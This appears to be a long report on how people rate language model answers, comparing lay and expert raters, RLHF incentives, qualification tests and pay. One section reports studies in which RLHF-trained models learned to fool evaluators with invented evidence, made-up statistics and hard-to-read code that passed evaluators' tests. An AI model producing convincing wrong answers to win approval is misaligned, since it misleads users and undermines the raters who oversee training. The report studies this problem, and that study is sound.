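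In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans messages about public policies and found that an AI label made no difference to how persuasive the messages were. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* that most participants believed the labels, yet the messages still shifted their views by almost 10 percentage points on average. The participants were lay readers forming opinions, with no errors to catch, but the result gives little reason to hope that reminding readers of the source will counteract persuasive prose.

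In an experiment described in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, which is partly why the predictions did not help them on average. Experts therefore do not always defer to AI. However, a prediction about a scan comes without the written reasons that a chatbot supplies, so the result does not show how radiologists would treat a well-argued mistake.

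### From ratings to training

Language models are usually trained on ratings through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), outlined in the first section. RLHF uses a second model, the reward model, which learns to predict raters' judgements and so also learns their mistakes.

A simple model shows what this rewards. Let p be the share of answers that are correct, a the chance that raters approve a correct answer, and f the chance that they approve a wrong one. The share of answers that raters approve is then

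approval = p × a + (1 − p) × f

Training can raise approval by making more answers correct or by making wrong answers more convincing. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and raters approve 80% of the correct ones and 41% of the wrong ones. Overall approval is then 60.5%. If the wrong answers become convincing enough for raters to approve 65% of them, approval rises to 72.5% with no increase in accuracy. To reach 72.5% through accuracy alone, the model would have to raise its share of correct answers from 50% to about 81%.

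The incentive to be right also shrinks as raters approve more wrong answers. At first, correcting a wrong answer raises its chance of approval by 39 percentage points, from 41% to 80%. Once raters approve 65% of wrong answers, the gain falls to 15 points. If raters caught more errors and approved only 20% of wrong answers, the gain would be 60 points.

The formula describes the incentive, but whether real training follows it has to be tested. Hosking and colleagues found that answers rated more assertive also tended to be rated higher in quality (a correlation of 0.68), but better answers may simply come across as more assertive. They also compared Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, with Cohere's Command models, whose training used preference scores in a more limited way. For the same quality score, Llama 2 was more assertive. The models differ in many other respects, and the researchers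 call the evidence preliminary.

### Evaluators before and after RLHF

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with RLHF and measured how well people judged the outputs. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a given problem.

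Thirty-five people hired online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers to the questions, and ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program. They could consult the passage or run the program on their own test cases, and they earned more for correct verdicts. They did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

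For the questions, the researchers used rewards from two models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests of each problem, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests. The table shows how often evaluators were wrong overall and how often they approved wrong answers (the false-positive rate).

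| Task and reward | Evaluator error, before → after | False positives, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators' recall on the first row fell from 59% to about 35%, counting a wrong answer as caught if they did not approve it. Their error rate of 58.5% was worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. The models hardly became more accurate, but approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the reward. This matches the formula's result when f increases and p does not.

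The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, this evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. After RLHF, evaluators found it more convincing, and in one case made-up statistics made them very confident that a wrong answer was right. Wrong programs after RLHF were harder to read, with fewer separate parts and more tangled logic, and they could pass every test an evaluator wrote. One passed four such tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

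Evaluators tried at least as hard after RLHF as before, which doesn't fit well with the idea that raters simply stop early. On questions, they used the full three minutes in both cases. On programs, they spent slightly longer after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. They still did worse, because the checks they thought of no longer exposed the error. For these evaluators at least, checking "stops early" only in the sense that it ends before they find the mistake.

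To test whether the flawed rewards caused the problem, Wen and colleagues also trained models using rewards based on whether their answers were actually correct. Accuracy then improved, and false positives rose much less.

### The dispute over Wen's experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training had left the question-answering model little chance of being right. The passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the code cut them off after fewer than 500. According to an estimate made with GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model was never given the passage, so it could only reward arguments for how they sounded. In the formula, p could barely rise, and the training could raise approval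 only through f.

The critics repeated the training for general preferences with a newer model, Llama 3.1, and gave the full passages to both it and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and higher reward no longer came with lower correctness. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the reward still did not diverge from correctness as it had in the original. The incentive to persuade presumably remained, so a model does not always learn to exploit it.

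A version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from Wen's team. They replied that cutting long texts is common in popular training software, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check long references. That fairly describes some rating work, but it is a weaker defence of the general claim about RLHF in their paper's title, since a developer who wants correct answers would normally make sure the reward model has the text it needs.

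The criticism affects the figures on evaluators less. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and the evaluators did see the passage, so the evaluators' results are still evidence that people given a few minutes approve many well-argued wrong answers. The criticism does cast doubt on how often ordinary training produces models that argue so well for wrong answers. The results on programs are also less affected. The code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but the critics wrote on LessWrong that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

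Both sides accept the general risk. Chandna and colleagues add that training on user feedback has already led systems in public use to mislead people. They distinguish user feedback from feedback by hired raters, whose work a developer can supervise and check.

### Time limits, skill and newer models

Most people need about a quarter of an hour to read a passage of 5,000 tokens, so Wen's evaluators, who had three minutes, had to search for the relevant lines or trust the quotations in the argument. Such limits are realistic for much of the feedback that developers collect, which Wen and colleagues describe as coming from anonymous users who may spend a minute on a comparison. An expert programme does not need limits nearly this tight. Neither Wen, Hosking nor Kabir varied the time, so we cannot tell from their studies how many of the missed errors evaluators would have caught with a longer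 limit.

All three groups also studied models from about 2023, and today's models make fewer of the mistakes those raters were looking for. The percentages should not be applied to current systems, for which they could be too high or too low. Rarer errors may be easier to overlook, because a rater who has found none in 50 answers expects none in the next, but raters may also have become warier of polished prose. The rerun by Chandna and colleagues used a newer model but no human raters, and the teachers in the experiment by Goulas and colleagues reviewed scores, so neither study settles the question.

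The effect of rater skill is also an open question. Wen and colleagues dropped ten of the 45 people they hired for the questions, including some who agreed blindly with the model. Even so, between 71% and 90% of the remaining evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more errors when judging the model's output after RLHF. These evaluators were good readers and student programmers, not specialists in the subjects of the passages or programs, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not study differences in ability. Extra time and subject knowledge may also help in different ways. A lay rater with an hour to spend on the alendronate answer could confirm the dose, the glass of water and the 30 minutes upright, and still see no reason to look up the guidance on breakfast.

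## What subject experts catch and what they miss

A pharmacist stops at the word "breakfast" in the alendronate answer because she already knows how patients must take the drug. Subject experts catch many errors like this that lay raters overlook, but they also miss some that anyone could find with a search engine. Several studies comparing experts with crowd workers tested careful reading more than subject knowledge.

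### What expertise adds

Experts can recognise a wrong fact without looking it up. In the study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, a scientist asked a model about "BVI noise", the sound a helicopter makes when a rotor blade cuts through the swirling air behind another blade. The model expanded the abbreviation as "Boundary Value Problem" instead of "Blade Vortex Interaction", then gave a consistent explanation of the wrong physics. Readers who did not know the abbreviation would have found no contradiction in the answer.

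Readers probably need outside knowledge to detect many factual errors. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) sorts the errors in a test set by what a reader needs to detect them. The surrounding text often reveals when a writer has used a word that means the opposite of what they intended, but most of the errors require outside knowledge. People wrote those texts, so the proportion may differ for language model outputs.

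Experts also know which claims to doubt. The lay rater in the previous section looked up the dose of alendronate because a dose is easy to search for. If an answer makes eight claims and each takes three minutes to check, a rater who doesn't know which ones are likely to be wrong needs 24 minutes to check them all, while a pharmacist who doubts only the advice about food needs three.

Checking also requires judgement about sources. A lay rater who searches for alendronate and food may find a leaflet that says to take it before eating and a web page that recommends food with any tablet that irritates the stomach. A pharmacist knows that the leaflet is more reliable, and that the advice to take ibuprofen with food does not apply to alendronate.

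Background knowledge may matter most for catching omissions. One scientist asked how engineers had measured the performance of a set of microphones. The answer correctly named four measurements but left out the sound level and frequency used for calibration and the conditions of the noise test. A lay rater would think the list was complete, but the experts knew that the results mean little without those details. Another scientist asked how manufacturers make diffractive optics, which bend light with fine surface patterns, but got a mostly accurate account of their properties and uses instead.

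### How far a search engine gets a non-expert

GPQA, a 2023 set of graduate-level science questions written to be hard to answer with a web search, gives some idea of how well searching can replace background knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a guide to AI benchmarks, reports that experts with PhDs answered 65% correctly, while skilled non-experts with web access answered 34% correctly. Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25%. A search would help much more on easier questions, so the 34% applies to the harder questions raters face.

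Models have since outscored the experts. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* listed a top score of 95.45%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, on the 198 hardest questions. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because their scores are too close together to distinguish them.

Suppose an expert gets 65% of such questions right and flags every model answer that differs from their own. If the model gets 95 of 100 questions right, and the expert's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the expert will flag about four of the five wrong answers, but also about 33 correct ones. Only about 11% of the flagged answers will be wrong.

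Rating an answer is easier than sitting an exam, since the rater can read the model's reasoning and look things up. A high GPQA score also does not mean that a model's longer answers are free of errors, because each GPQA question has one correct option, while a chatbot's answer may contain dozens of claims and omissions. Still, on questions as hard as GPQA's, an expert's disagreement alone is weak evidence that the model is wrong, so a programme should ask raters for a source or a derivation with each error they flag.

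### Planted errors and everyday questions

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) planted errors in answers to see which flaws raters would notice. They had GPT-4 answer 40 everyday questions in 12 ways, varying the length, the number of factual errors and the quality of the English, and edited the answers by hand where it had not followed instructions. Raters saw two answers to the same question and chose the better one or declared a tie. The 377 crowd workers, hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, judged all 5,280 pairings, and 20 "experts" judged a sample of 200.

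The researchers turned these choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player's score rises with each win and falls with each loss. The difference between two ratings gives the expected result:

expected score of A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

When the researchers asked about accuracy alone, crowd workers' judgements gave short correct answers a rating of 963 and short answers with several major errors a rating of 955. By the rating formula, which counts a tie as half a win and gives 50% for equal ratings, the correct answer would win about 51% of the time.

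Both groups' ratings give the following expected overall quality scores for a correct answer of about 100 words and a flawed one of the same length.

| Flaw in the other answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error | 52% | 54% |
| Several minor factual errors | 58% | 69% |
| Several major factual errors | 59% | 83% |
| Spelling mistakes | 57% | 53% |
| Grammatical mistakes | 61% | 58% |

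Crowd workers penalised bad grammar about as much as several major factual errors. The experts cared far more about the facts, but one minor error, such as an invented name or a wrong number, hardly affected their choices. They rated a long answer with one minor error (1137) well above a short answer with none (1029). Some kinds of answer appeared in as few as 28 of the experts' comparisons, so the small differences in the table may be due to chance.

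These experts had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. Wu and Aji deliberately left out questions that needed specialist knowledge, and one of the major errors they tested was advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. Most adults can reject that without training, so the crowd's poor results more likely reflect inattention than ignorance. The experiment is weak evidence of how a doctor would compare with a lay reader on a medical answer.

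### Translators and crowd workers

Translation is a better test of subject knowledge. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators and crowd workers score the same translations of news articles from 0 (no meaning preserved) to 6 (perfect). Each text had ten translations, some by people and some by machines.

For English to German, both groups gave the best human translation a similar average score, 5.31 from the crowd and 5.16 from the professionals. The weakest machine system got 4.85 from the crowd but only 3.32 from the professionals. General strictness cannot explain this gap, because stricter raters would have marked down the human translation too. For Chinese to English, the professionals were stricter with everything, but the two groups also ranked the translations differently. The professionals put the two human translations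 first and second, while the crowd put a machine system first and one of the human translations seventh.

The published rankings agreed closely for English to German, with a correlation of 0.94 (1 would mean identical orders), but much less for Chinese to English, with a correlation of 0.34. The professionals scored the Chinese to English machine systems within 0.14 points of each other, compared with 0.63 for English to German. Lay raters may therefore be good enough to rank systems that differ widely in quality, but least reliable when a developer is comparing two good versions of the same model.

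Crowd workers also marked down good translations. One of the German versions was an existing human translation that linguists had reworded as freely as they could. Professionals ranked it third, above every machine system, while the crowd ranked it fifth, below two machine systems. Freitag and colleagues suspect that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to compare with the original. Subject knowledge can improve precision in an expert programme in the same way, since a specialist is less likely to flag a correct answer just because its phrasing is unusual.

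A separate group of professionals marked individual errors instead of scoring each sentence. They ranked the systems in much the same order, which suggests that the professionals' ranking does not depend on one group of raters or one rating method. Professionals agree much better about a system's average quality than about whether a particular sentence is good. The two groups' judgements of single sentences correlated at only about 0.5.

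### What scientists noticed in answers about their own papers

Martin-Boyle and colleagues studied which errors experts find without help. To build a list of error types, two scientists on the team and a language model specialist first described in their own words the faults in 68 questions and answers about papers the two scientists had written. Of the 49 descriptions, 15 came only from the scientists and 14 only from the model specialist. The team then sorted the descriptions into 20 error patterns in seven categories: incorrect answers, hallucinations, incomplete answers, misread questions, failures to combine information, formatting problems and system failures.

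Ten other scientists, with 10 to 45 years of research experience, each wrote 12 questions about three of their own papers. As they first read the model's answers, they said their reactions aloud and pointed out anything that seemed wrong. They then went through the answers again with 34 questions based on the list. The table shows how many of the ten noted some of the errors at each stage.

| Error | Unaided | With the list |
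|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted the paper's content | 10 | 0 |
| Right in outline but wrong in detail | 8 | 2 |
| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Misunderstood the question | 8 | 1 |
| Left out important references | 2 | 3 |
| Invented page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Invented all or part of a citation | 1 | 8 |

Without help, the scientists were good at judging whether the model had understood the science, but they hardly looked at the references. Only one deliberately checked the citations, and another noticed a faulty one because their own name was wrong in it. A lay rater with a library catalogue could have found the errors they missed. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the scientists did not know that models invent references, and that checking them would have taken too much of a two-hour session.

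A programme could therefore have an assistant or a program look up citations, leaving specialists more time for the content. But it should not limit experts to a fixed list of errors. Unaided, two or three scientists each noticed invented equations, false technical claims and false statements about related research, all of which the team then added to its original list.

It is less clear how much of the improvement was due to the list. Every scientist used it on a second reading, and a second reading without it might also have turned up more errors. A control group that read the answers twice without the list would have separated the two effects. The figures are also counts of scientists, not errors, so they do not give recall. The model, Mixtral 8x7B, is older and fairly small, and newer models may invent fewer citations. The scientists' habit of not checking citations does not depend on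 the model, but it may have changed as invented citations have become better known.

### Errors that careful readers overlook

Experts can miss errors even when they have all the information they need. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025) studied the task of deciding whether a short text, such as a summary, is consistent with its source. This task needs no outside knowledge. They took examples from four published datasets and relabelled them with language models. Where the models disagreed with the original label, two of the researchers served as the experts and judged the example separately, without seeing either label.

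The two experts gave the same label to 76% of these examples (kappa 0.49). After discussing their differences, they agreed on 93% (kappa 0.85). Of the labels they changed, 69% went from consistent to inconsistent, typically because one expert had found a contradiction that the other missed. Both knew the task well and had only short texts to compare. Checking medical answers takes far more outside knowledge, so experts who rate them probably miss errors on a first pass too.

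The crowd workers did much worse. Three people labelled each of 400 examples, and their agreement was barely above chance (0.07). Of the texts that all three called consistent, 38% contained an inconsistency. On F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, the crowd's majority vote scored 0.53 and the models scored 0.83. Counting a text as inconsistent if at least one worker objected raised the crowd's score to 0.64, so the majority had sometimes outvoted the only person who saw the error.

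The comparison favours the models, however. The researchers kept the original label wherever the models agreed with it, so any mistake the models shared with the original annotators counted as a correct answer for the models. The experts have no score because their decisions set the final labels. The study does show that published human labels contain many errors. Between 6% and 21% of the labels in the sample were wrong, depending on the dataset.

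The researchers also compared crowd workers' and experts' ratings of news summaries from an older dataset. The crowd workers agreed with each other fairly well. Their Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) was 0.50, and the experts' was 0.58. But the two groups' ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04. Lay raters may agree with each other only because they share the same misleading impression.

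*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) used a model to find possible errors in summaries that people had already labelled, and its authors then checked the model's suggestions. Of 500 summaries that the earlier annotators had passed as consistent, 128 contained inconsistencies. Known errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131, so the original labels had covered at most 76% of the errors. Even the authors could not decide whether some of the suggestions were errors.

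### How much of the difference comes from expertise

Expert raters usually differ from crowd raters in more than knowledge. They may also have different pay, more time or better instructions, and any of these could account for part of the gap between the two groups' ratings.

| Study | Who the experts were | Other differences from the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Aji | 20 people with master's degrees | Experts took about two minutes per comparison, and crowd workers could submit after 20 seconds. Both had the same instructions. |
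| Freitag and colleagues | Professional translators | Three professionals scored each segment, compared with one crowd worker. Both used the same scale. |
| Nahum and colleagues | Two of the researchers | Experts knew the guidelines well and discussed disagreements. Crowd workers had at most six minutes per example and earned little. |

In the study by Nahum and colleagues, these differences are too large to credit the results to expertise. The researchers paid about $572 for 1,200 accepted crowd labels, including two small pilots, or roughly 48 cents each. They rejected almost half of the submitted work, often because workers had copied their explanations or contradicted their own labels. They chose to study crowd workers with no special training, and say that trained ones might do better. Their figures are best read as a comparison of two ways of organising the work.

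Freitag and colleagues provide the best evidence that knowledge itself matters. Averaging three scores per segment reduces random error, which could explain part of the difference in rankings. It cannot explain why translators and crowd workers gave almost the same score to the best German translation but very different scores to the weakest, because both averages cover too many ratings for chance to matter much. Translators may still have worked more carefully because translation is their profession, and the study cannot separate the effect of care from that of knowledge. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) examined the choice of raters separately from the amount of surrounding text and the quality of the reference translations. Freitag and colleagues cite it as evidence that professionals can tell human from machine translations when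 crowd workers cannot.

Raters labelled as experts do not always judge better than others. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people decided whether the word "they" in a text referred to one person or several. Crowd workers who had listed the English language as their field of expertise were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for other crowd workers. Students recruited locally scored 80.8%, even though English was not their first language. The paper suggests that the recruitment site had not made clear that "English language" expertise meant linguistics. The students may also have been more motivated, so their higher score may reflect how they were recruited more than what they knew.

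A cleaner experiment would give pharmacists and lay raters the same answers about medicines, the same form, and equal pay and time. It would test the effect of time separately. The answers would include some errors that need specialist knowledge to find and some that any careful reader could find. If expertise is what matters, the pharmacists should have a large advantage on the specialist errors and little or none on the others.

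### Limits of expert judgement

The scientists in the study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues had written the papers themselves, so most programmes will use experts who know the material less well. A physicist can judge whether an explanation of diffraction is sound, but will not necessarily know that an answer ignored a section of a particular paper. One of the scientists worried that readers in general could not notice such a gap unless they had read the paper closely. Programmes that recruit by broad field, such as "medicine" or "law", should expect their experts to recognise fewer errors than the scientists in the table did.

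Experts' knowledge can also be out of date. In 2000, American paediatricians advised parents not to give peanuts to children at high risk of allergies until the age of three. Guidelines from 2017 recommend introducing peanuts in the first year for many such children. A doctor who did not know about the change might mark a correct answer as dangerous, with more confidence than a lay rater would. None of the studies above measured how often this happens. Asking experts for a current source would help with their corrections, but not with outdated claims they accept because they learned them in training.

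Time limits how deeply even experts can check answers. Each of the ten scientists had two hours for 12 answers, two readings and an interview, which leaves less than ten minutes per answer. Several found the 34 questions tiring, so a longer list may help raters catch more kinds of error at first but make them less careful later in the session.

Experts may disagree because they want different things from an answer. Some of the scientists wanted full technical detail, while others criticised the same level of detail as wordy. Some liked the model's statements that it lacked information, and others found them frustrating. Translators also differed. For Chinese to English, the most severe of the six gave 79% more penalty points than the most lenient, although each rated a similar amount of output from every system. Some of that difference may come from missed errors and some from different standards.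 Experts can settle by discussion whether alendronate should be taken with breakfast, but how much detail an answer needs depends on its intended reader, which the programme has to decide.

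## Recruiting and qualifying expert raters

A programme using pharmacists to rate answers about medicines has to decide whom to accept and which questions each person may rate. Most recruiters start with credentials, because a register of licensed pharmacists quickly rules out people who falsely claim to be one. A licence shows that someone once learned the subject, but it is weaker evidence that they will notice one wrong sentence among four correct ones.

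### Credentials

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how models handle conversations about health, is the best-known case of recruiting raters by credential. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, and it marks answers in 5,000 conversations against criteria that physicians wrote. The National Law Review adds that the physicians came from 26 specialties. That averages about ten physicians per specialty and 19 conversations per physician. These totals don't show whether a cardiologist wrote the criteria for questions about the heart. The share of items judged by someone in the relevant specialty would be more useful.

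Physicians also vary widely in experience. For *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) had 141 licensed physicians write 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria, and had each case reviewed by a physician who had not written it. To decide how many criteria a good answer should meet, the researchers asked hospital doctors to answer 285 of the cases and a separate group of doctors to mark the answers. The doctors' answers met an average of 10.2 of the 30 criteria, so the researchers set 10 as the score at which a model's answer starts to earn credit.

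The pool of 135 doctors that wrote and marked these answers included 80 residents, the most junior grade, and one chief physician. More senior doctors might have met more of the criteria or marked more strictly, so the threshold depends partly on who was recruited. The doctors may also have left out points that seemed obvious to them, so their low average does not prove that they knew too little.

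### Matching raters to questions

A coordinator can match questions to raters by working out what a rater needs to know to notice the most likely mistake. For the alendronate answer, the rater needs to know how food affects the drug. A pharmacist or a bone specialist will know this, but a surgeon with an equally good medical degree may not.

Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) matched raters by region as well as language for *MENLO*, a dataset built at Meta to test whether models write like native speakers in 47 language varieties and get local facts right. They recruited native speakers from each variety's region, so people from Mexico and people from Spain rated different Spanish answers.

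Even matching raters to questions by country can be too broad. One Swedish question in *MENLO* is about a food stall in Helsingborg known for its "night food". An answer that links such food to the habits of dockers and sailors received a grade of 5 out of 5, while one that denies it has any particular history there received a 3. A Swedish rater from another city may not know which is right.

Raters also need to be able to decline a question. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relayed a TechCrunch report that Google had largely removed this option for contractors at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic who rated its Gemini models. Earlier guidelines had told them to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)". The new guidelines told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note that the subject was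 outside their field. According to Engadget, a contractor objected that ratings could become less accurate if difficult questions no longer went to people who knew more.

Google replied that the ratings have no direct impact. In a later statement, quoted in Digitpatrox's *Google’s contractors told to evaluate Gemini responses outside their expertise*, it said that raters also give feedback on "style, format, and other factors". This is a fair point about style, because a doctor can judge whether a legal answer is well organised, but it does not answer the objection about accuracy. A lay rater who marks only the parts of the alendronate answer she understands will still approve the advice about breakfast, because she understands that sentence. Her note would help only if somebody used it to discard her accuracy score or send the answer to a pharmacist.

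### A test with fluent errors

Credentials and matching narrow the pool of applicants, and a test can then show whether the remaining applicants find mistakes. The test has to include fluent errors, because lay applicants find obvious ones as easily as pharmacists do.

Suppose 20 of 100 applicants really are pharmacists and the other 80 are lay people. The test contains ten errors, and applicants pass if they find at least seven. Both groups find 95% of visible errors, but pharmacists find 80% of fluent errors and lay applicants only 30%. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that an applicant's chance of finding one error does not depend on whether they found another.

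| Errors in the test | Pharmacists who pass | Lay applicants who pass | Share of passes who are pharmacists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 visible | over 99% | over 99% | 20% |
| 5 visible, 5 fluent | 98% | 40% | 38% |
| 10 fluent | 88% | 1% | 95% |

Almost everyone passes the test of visible errors, so the programme ends up with the same mix of people that applied. About 32 lay applicants still pass the mixed test, alongside 20 pharmacists, because the visible errors supply five easy points. A programme that includes visible errors, perhaps to catch people who are not reading, should score them separately.

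With ten fluent errors, the test rejects about one in eight pharmacists. If pharmacists are scarce, the programme can lower the pass mark to six, which would admit 97% of pharmacists and 5% of lay applicants.

The test also needs correct statements that sound doubtful, such as the instruction to stay upright for half an hour after taking alendronate. Otherwise, an applicant can pass by flagging everything. Errors that experts have found in real model answers make better test items than invented errors, which may be easier to spot.

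For *MENLO*, researchers screened more than 1,000 people, using tests to filter out unreliable annotators. At least three annotators graded each pair of answers, and the researchers trained one or two experts per language to give the annotators feedback and provide reference grades for some of the answers. When the researchers later tested model graders, they used the expert's grade where there was one and the annotators' average elsewhere.

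If only one expert sets the reference grades for a language, that expert's mistakes are treated as correct, and an annotator who grades those answers correctly will appear to be wrong. Having a second expert check every reference grade could be expensive, but checking the grades for the 20 or so answers in a qualifying test would take a few hours.

### Raters who pass and then fail

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives unusually full figures on what happened to its raters, who were crowd workers, not subject experts. The workers saw a question, its correct answer and a paragraph by a language model. They had to record whether the paragraph's main answer was right and how confidently the paragraph stated it.

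The researchers first gave 117 workers one question with three such paragraphs, and 32 gave the expected judgements. Those 32 took a test lasting about an hour, and the researchers kept the best 15. They had chosen test items with clear answers, but the real work included paragraphs with ambiguous wording. Five of the 15 had perfect test scores, yet their agreement with the model Claude 2.0 then fell below a kappa of 0.40, compared with about 0.74 for workers overall. The researchers stopped working with these five and deleted their labels, which left ten of the original 117 workers.

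The test may be partly to blame, since it was clear-cut and did not require workers to interpret vague wording. The five may also have become careless once they had the job. Either way, a perfect score on an hour-long test did not guarantee good work afterwards.

It is risky to choose which raters to keep by their agreement with a model. Doing so did less harm here because the workers had the correct answer in front of them. In an expert programme, a pharmacist who catches errors that the model misses would look unreliable, while a worker who pasted every item into Claude would look excellent. It is safer to check raters against items that other experts have verified.

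A programme with a strict removal rule can also lose good raters. Suppose a programme hides five fluent errors in each rater's work every month and dismisses anyone who misses three or more. A rater who finds 30% of such errors will fail the first check 84% of the time, while a pharmacist who finds 80% will fail it only 6% of the time. But over twelve monthly checks, the pharmacist has a 51% chance of failing at least once. Adding up the results over several months before dismissing anyone would greatly reduce this risk. If the programme removes someone, it should also review their earlier ratings, because their work may have been poor for some time before they failed.

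### The market for expert raters

Organisations often design the rating task themselves and hire outsiders to do most of the rating. The *MENLO* team first tried the task in five languages they spoke, and struggled to agree on some of the prompts. They then revised the prompts and guidelines before hiring raters for all 47 language varieties through outside firms.

Specialist companies now supply experts on a large scale. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor, whose clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic, hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025. An AI system interviews applicants by video, and the company asks a small percentage of them to share their screens. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* (a Swedish article on what doctors and lawyers earn from training AI) reports a claim by Mercor's chief executive that AI laboratories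 want three to four times as many experts as the company can provide. He has an interest in saying so, but high pay suggests that experts are hard to find.

| Type of work | Pay per hour | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks | $12–25 | Dagens PS |
| Average AI trainer | $31 | Dagens PS |
| Lawyers, Mercor | $60–150 | Dagens PS |
| Doctors, Mercor | $110–250 | Dagens PS |
| Software engineers | up to $120 | PYMNTS |
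| Condensed matter physicists | $170 | PYMNTS |
| Civil rights attorneys | up to $400 | PYMNTS |

The last three figures come from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Most figures in the table come from advertisements, and actual pay can be much lower. Dagens PS reports, citing a Finnish broadcaster, that a company recruited Swedish-speaking annotators with a promise of at least €26 an hour, while workers on LinkedIn described earning as little as €3. Rates for similar work also differ widely between companies. *The AI Training Rate Card*, compiled by the job board AITraining.jobs in late 2026, found advertised rates for law, medicine and finance ranging from $24 an hour at one company to $300 at another.

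The same PYMNTS article reports that experts make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a platform long used to recruit lay people for research. That share and Mercor's hiring suggest substantial demand for experts, but measuring how fast the workforce has shifted towards specialists would require figures for earlier years.

Because experts are paid more, it is important to choose which answers they review. Mercor pays them an average of $111 an hour, compared with $31 for AI trainers in general. Suppose a rater spends ten minutes on each of 100 answers, two of which contain a fluent error. At the detection rates from the test above, a lay rater would find 0.6 errors on average for $517, while an expert would find 1.6 for $1,850. The programme would pay about $1,330 for one more error found. If it sent experts only questions on which a fifth of the answers had errors, each additional error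 found would cost about $133. These amounts exclude Mercor's fee.

Many contractors are hired to do more than rate ordinary answers. According to Dagens PS, experts write legal questions, clinical cases and mathematical problems hard enough to make a model fail, and then correct its answer. This helps developers find weaknesses, but they cannot use the failure rate on such questions to estimate how often the model is wrong in ordinary use.

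Unpaid recruitment tests may drive away the experts they are meant to find, because a doctor with a full-time job is less likely to take an hour-long unpaid test than somebody who badly needs the money. Dagens PS reports frequent complaints on Reddit about unpaid tests and interviews that led to no work.

### Pay per item

Paying raters for each answer they complete rewards speed. Band and colleagues averaged 1.3 minutes per task when they tried the work themselves. They allowed workers three minutes and paid $0.85 per task, which comes to $17 an hour for a worker who used the full time. A worker who matched the researchers' pace would have earned about $39 an hour.

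Paying per answer can give experts a stronger incentive to rush, because checking an answer takes much longer than reading it. A pharmacist paid $5 per answer earns $150 an hour if she spends two minutes on each, but $30 an hour if she spends ten. Since most answers are correct, her quick approvals will usually be right, and the programme may not notice that she isn't checking properly until she approves a dangerous answer.

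Paying raters per item can also undermine matching. A rater who reads a question, realises it is outside her field and skips it is not paid for that time unless the programme also pays for skipped items.

Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing, but the organisation then has to check that people are working during the hours they bill. Mercor, for example, requires contractors to install time-tracking software. None of the rater studies described here compared the same people under both kinds of pay, so the size of the effect on missed errors is unknown.

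### Raters who use chatbots

Raters can also work faster by having a chatbot do the rating. The best figures come from a related task, writing summaries. For *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, researchers asked 161 workers on Prolific to summarise scientific abstracts, and trained a classifier to recognise text written by a language model. They estimated that a language model wrote about a third of the summaries.

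In a second experiment, with 720 workers, the researchers tried to discourage the use of language models. Estimated use fell from 27.6% to 15.9% when they asked workers directly not to use one and showed the abstract as an image so that workers could not copy the text. Asking for a summary "in your own words" made no clear difference. Of 31 workers whose summaries showed strong signs of a language model, only 11 admitted using one.

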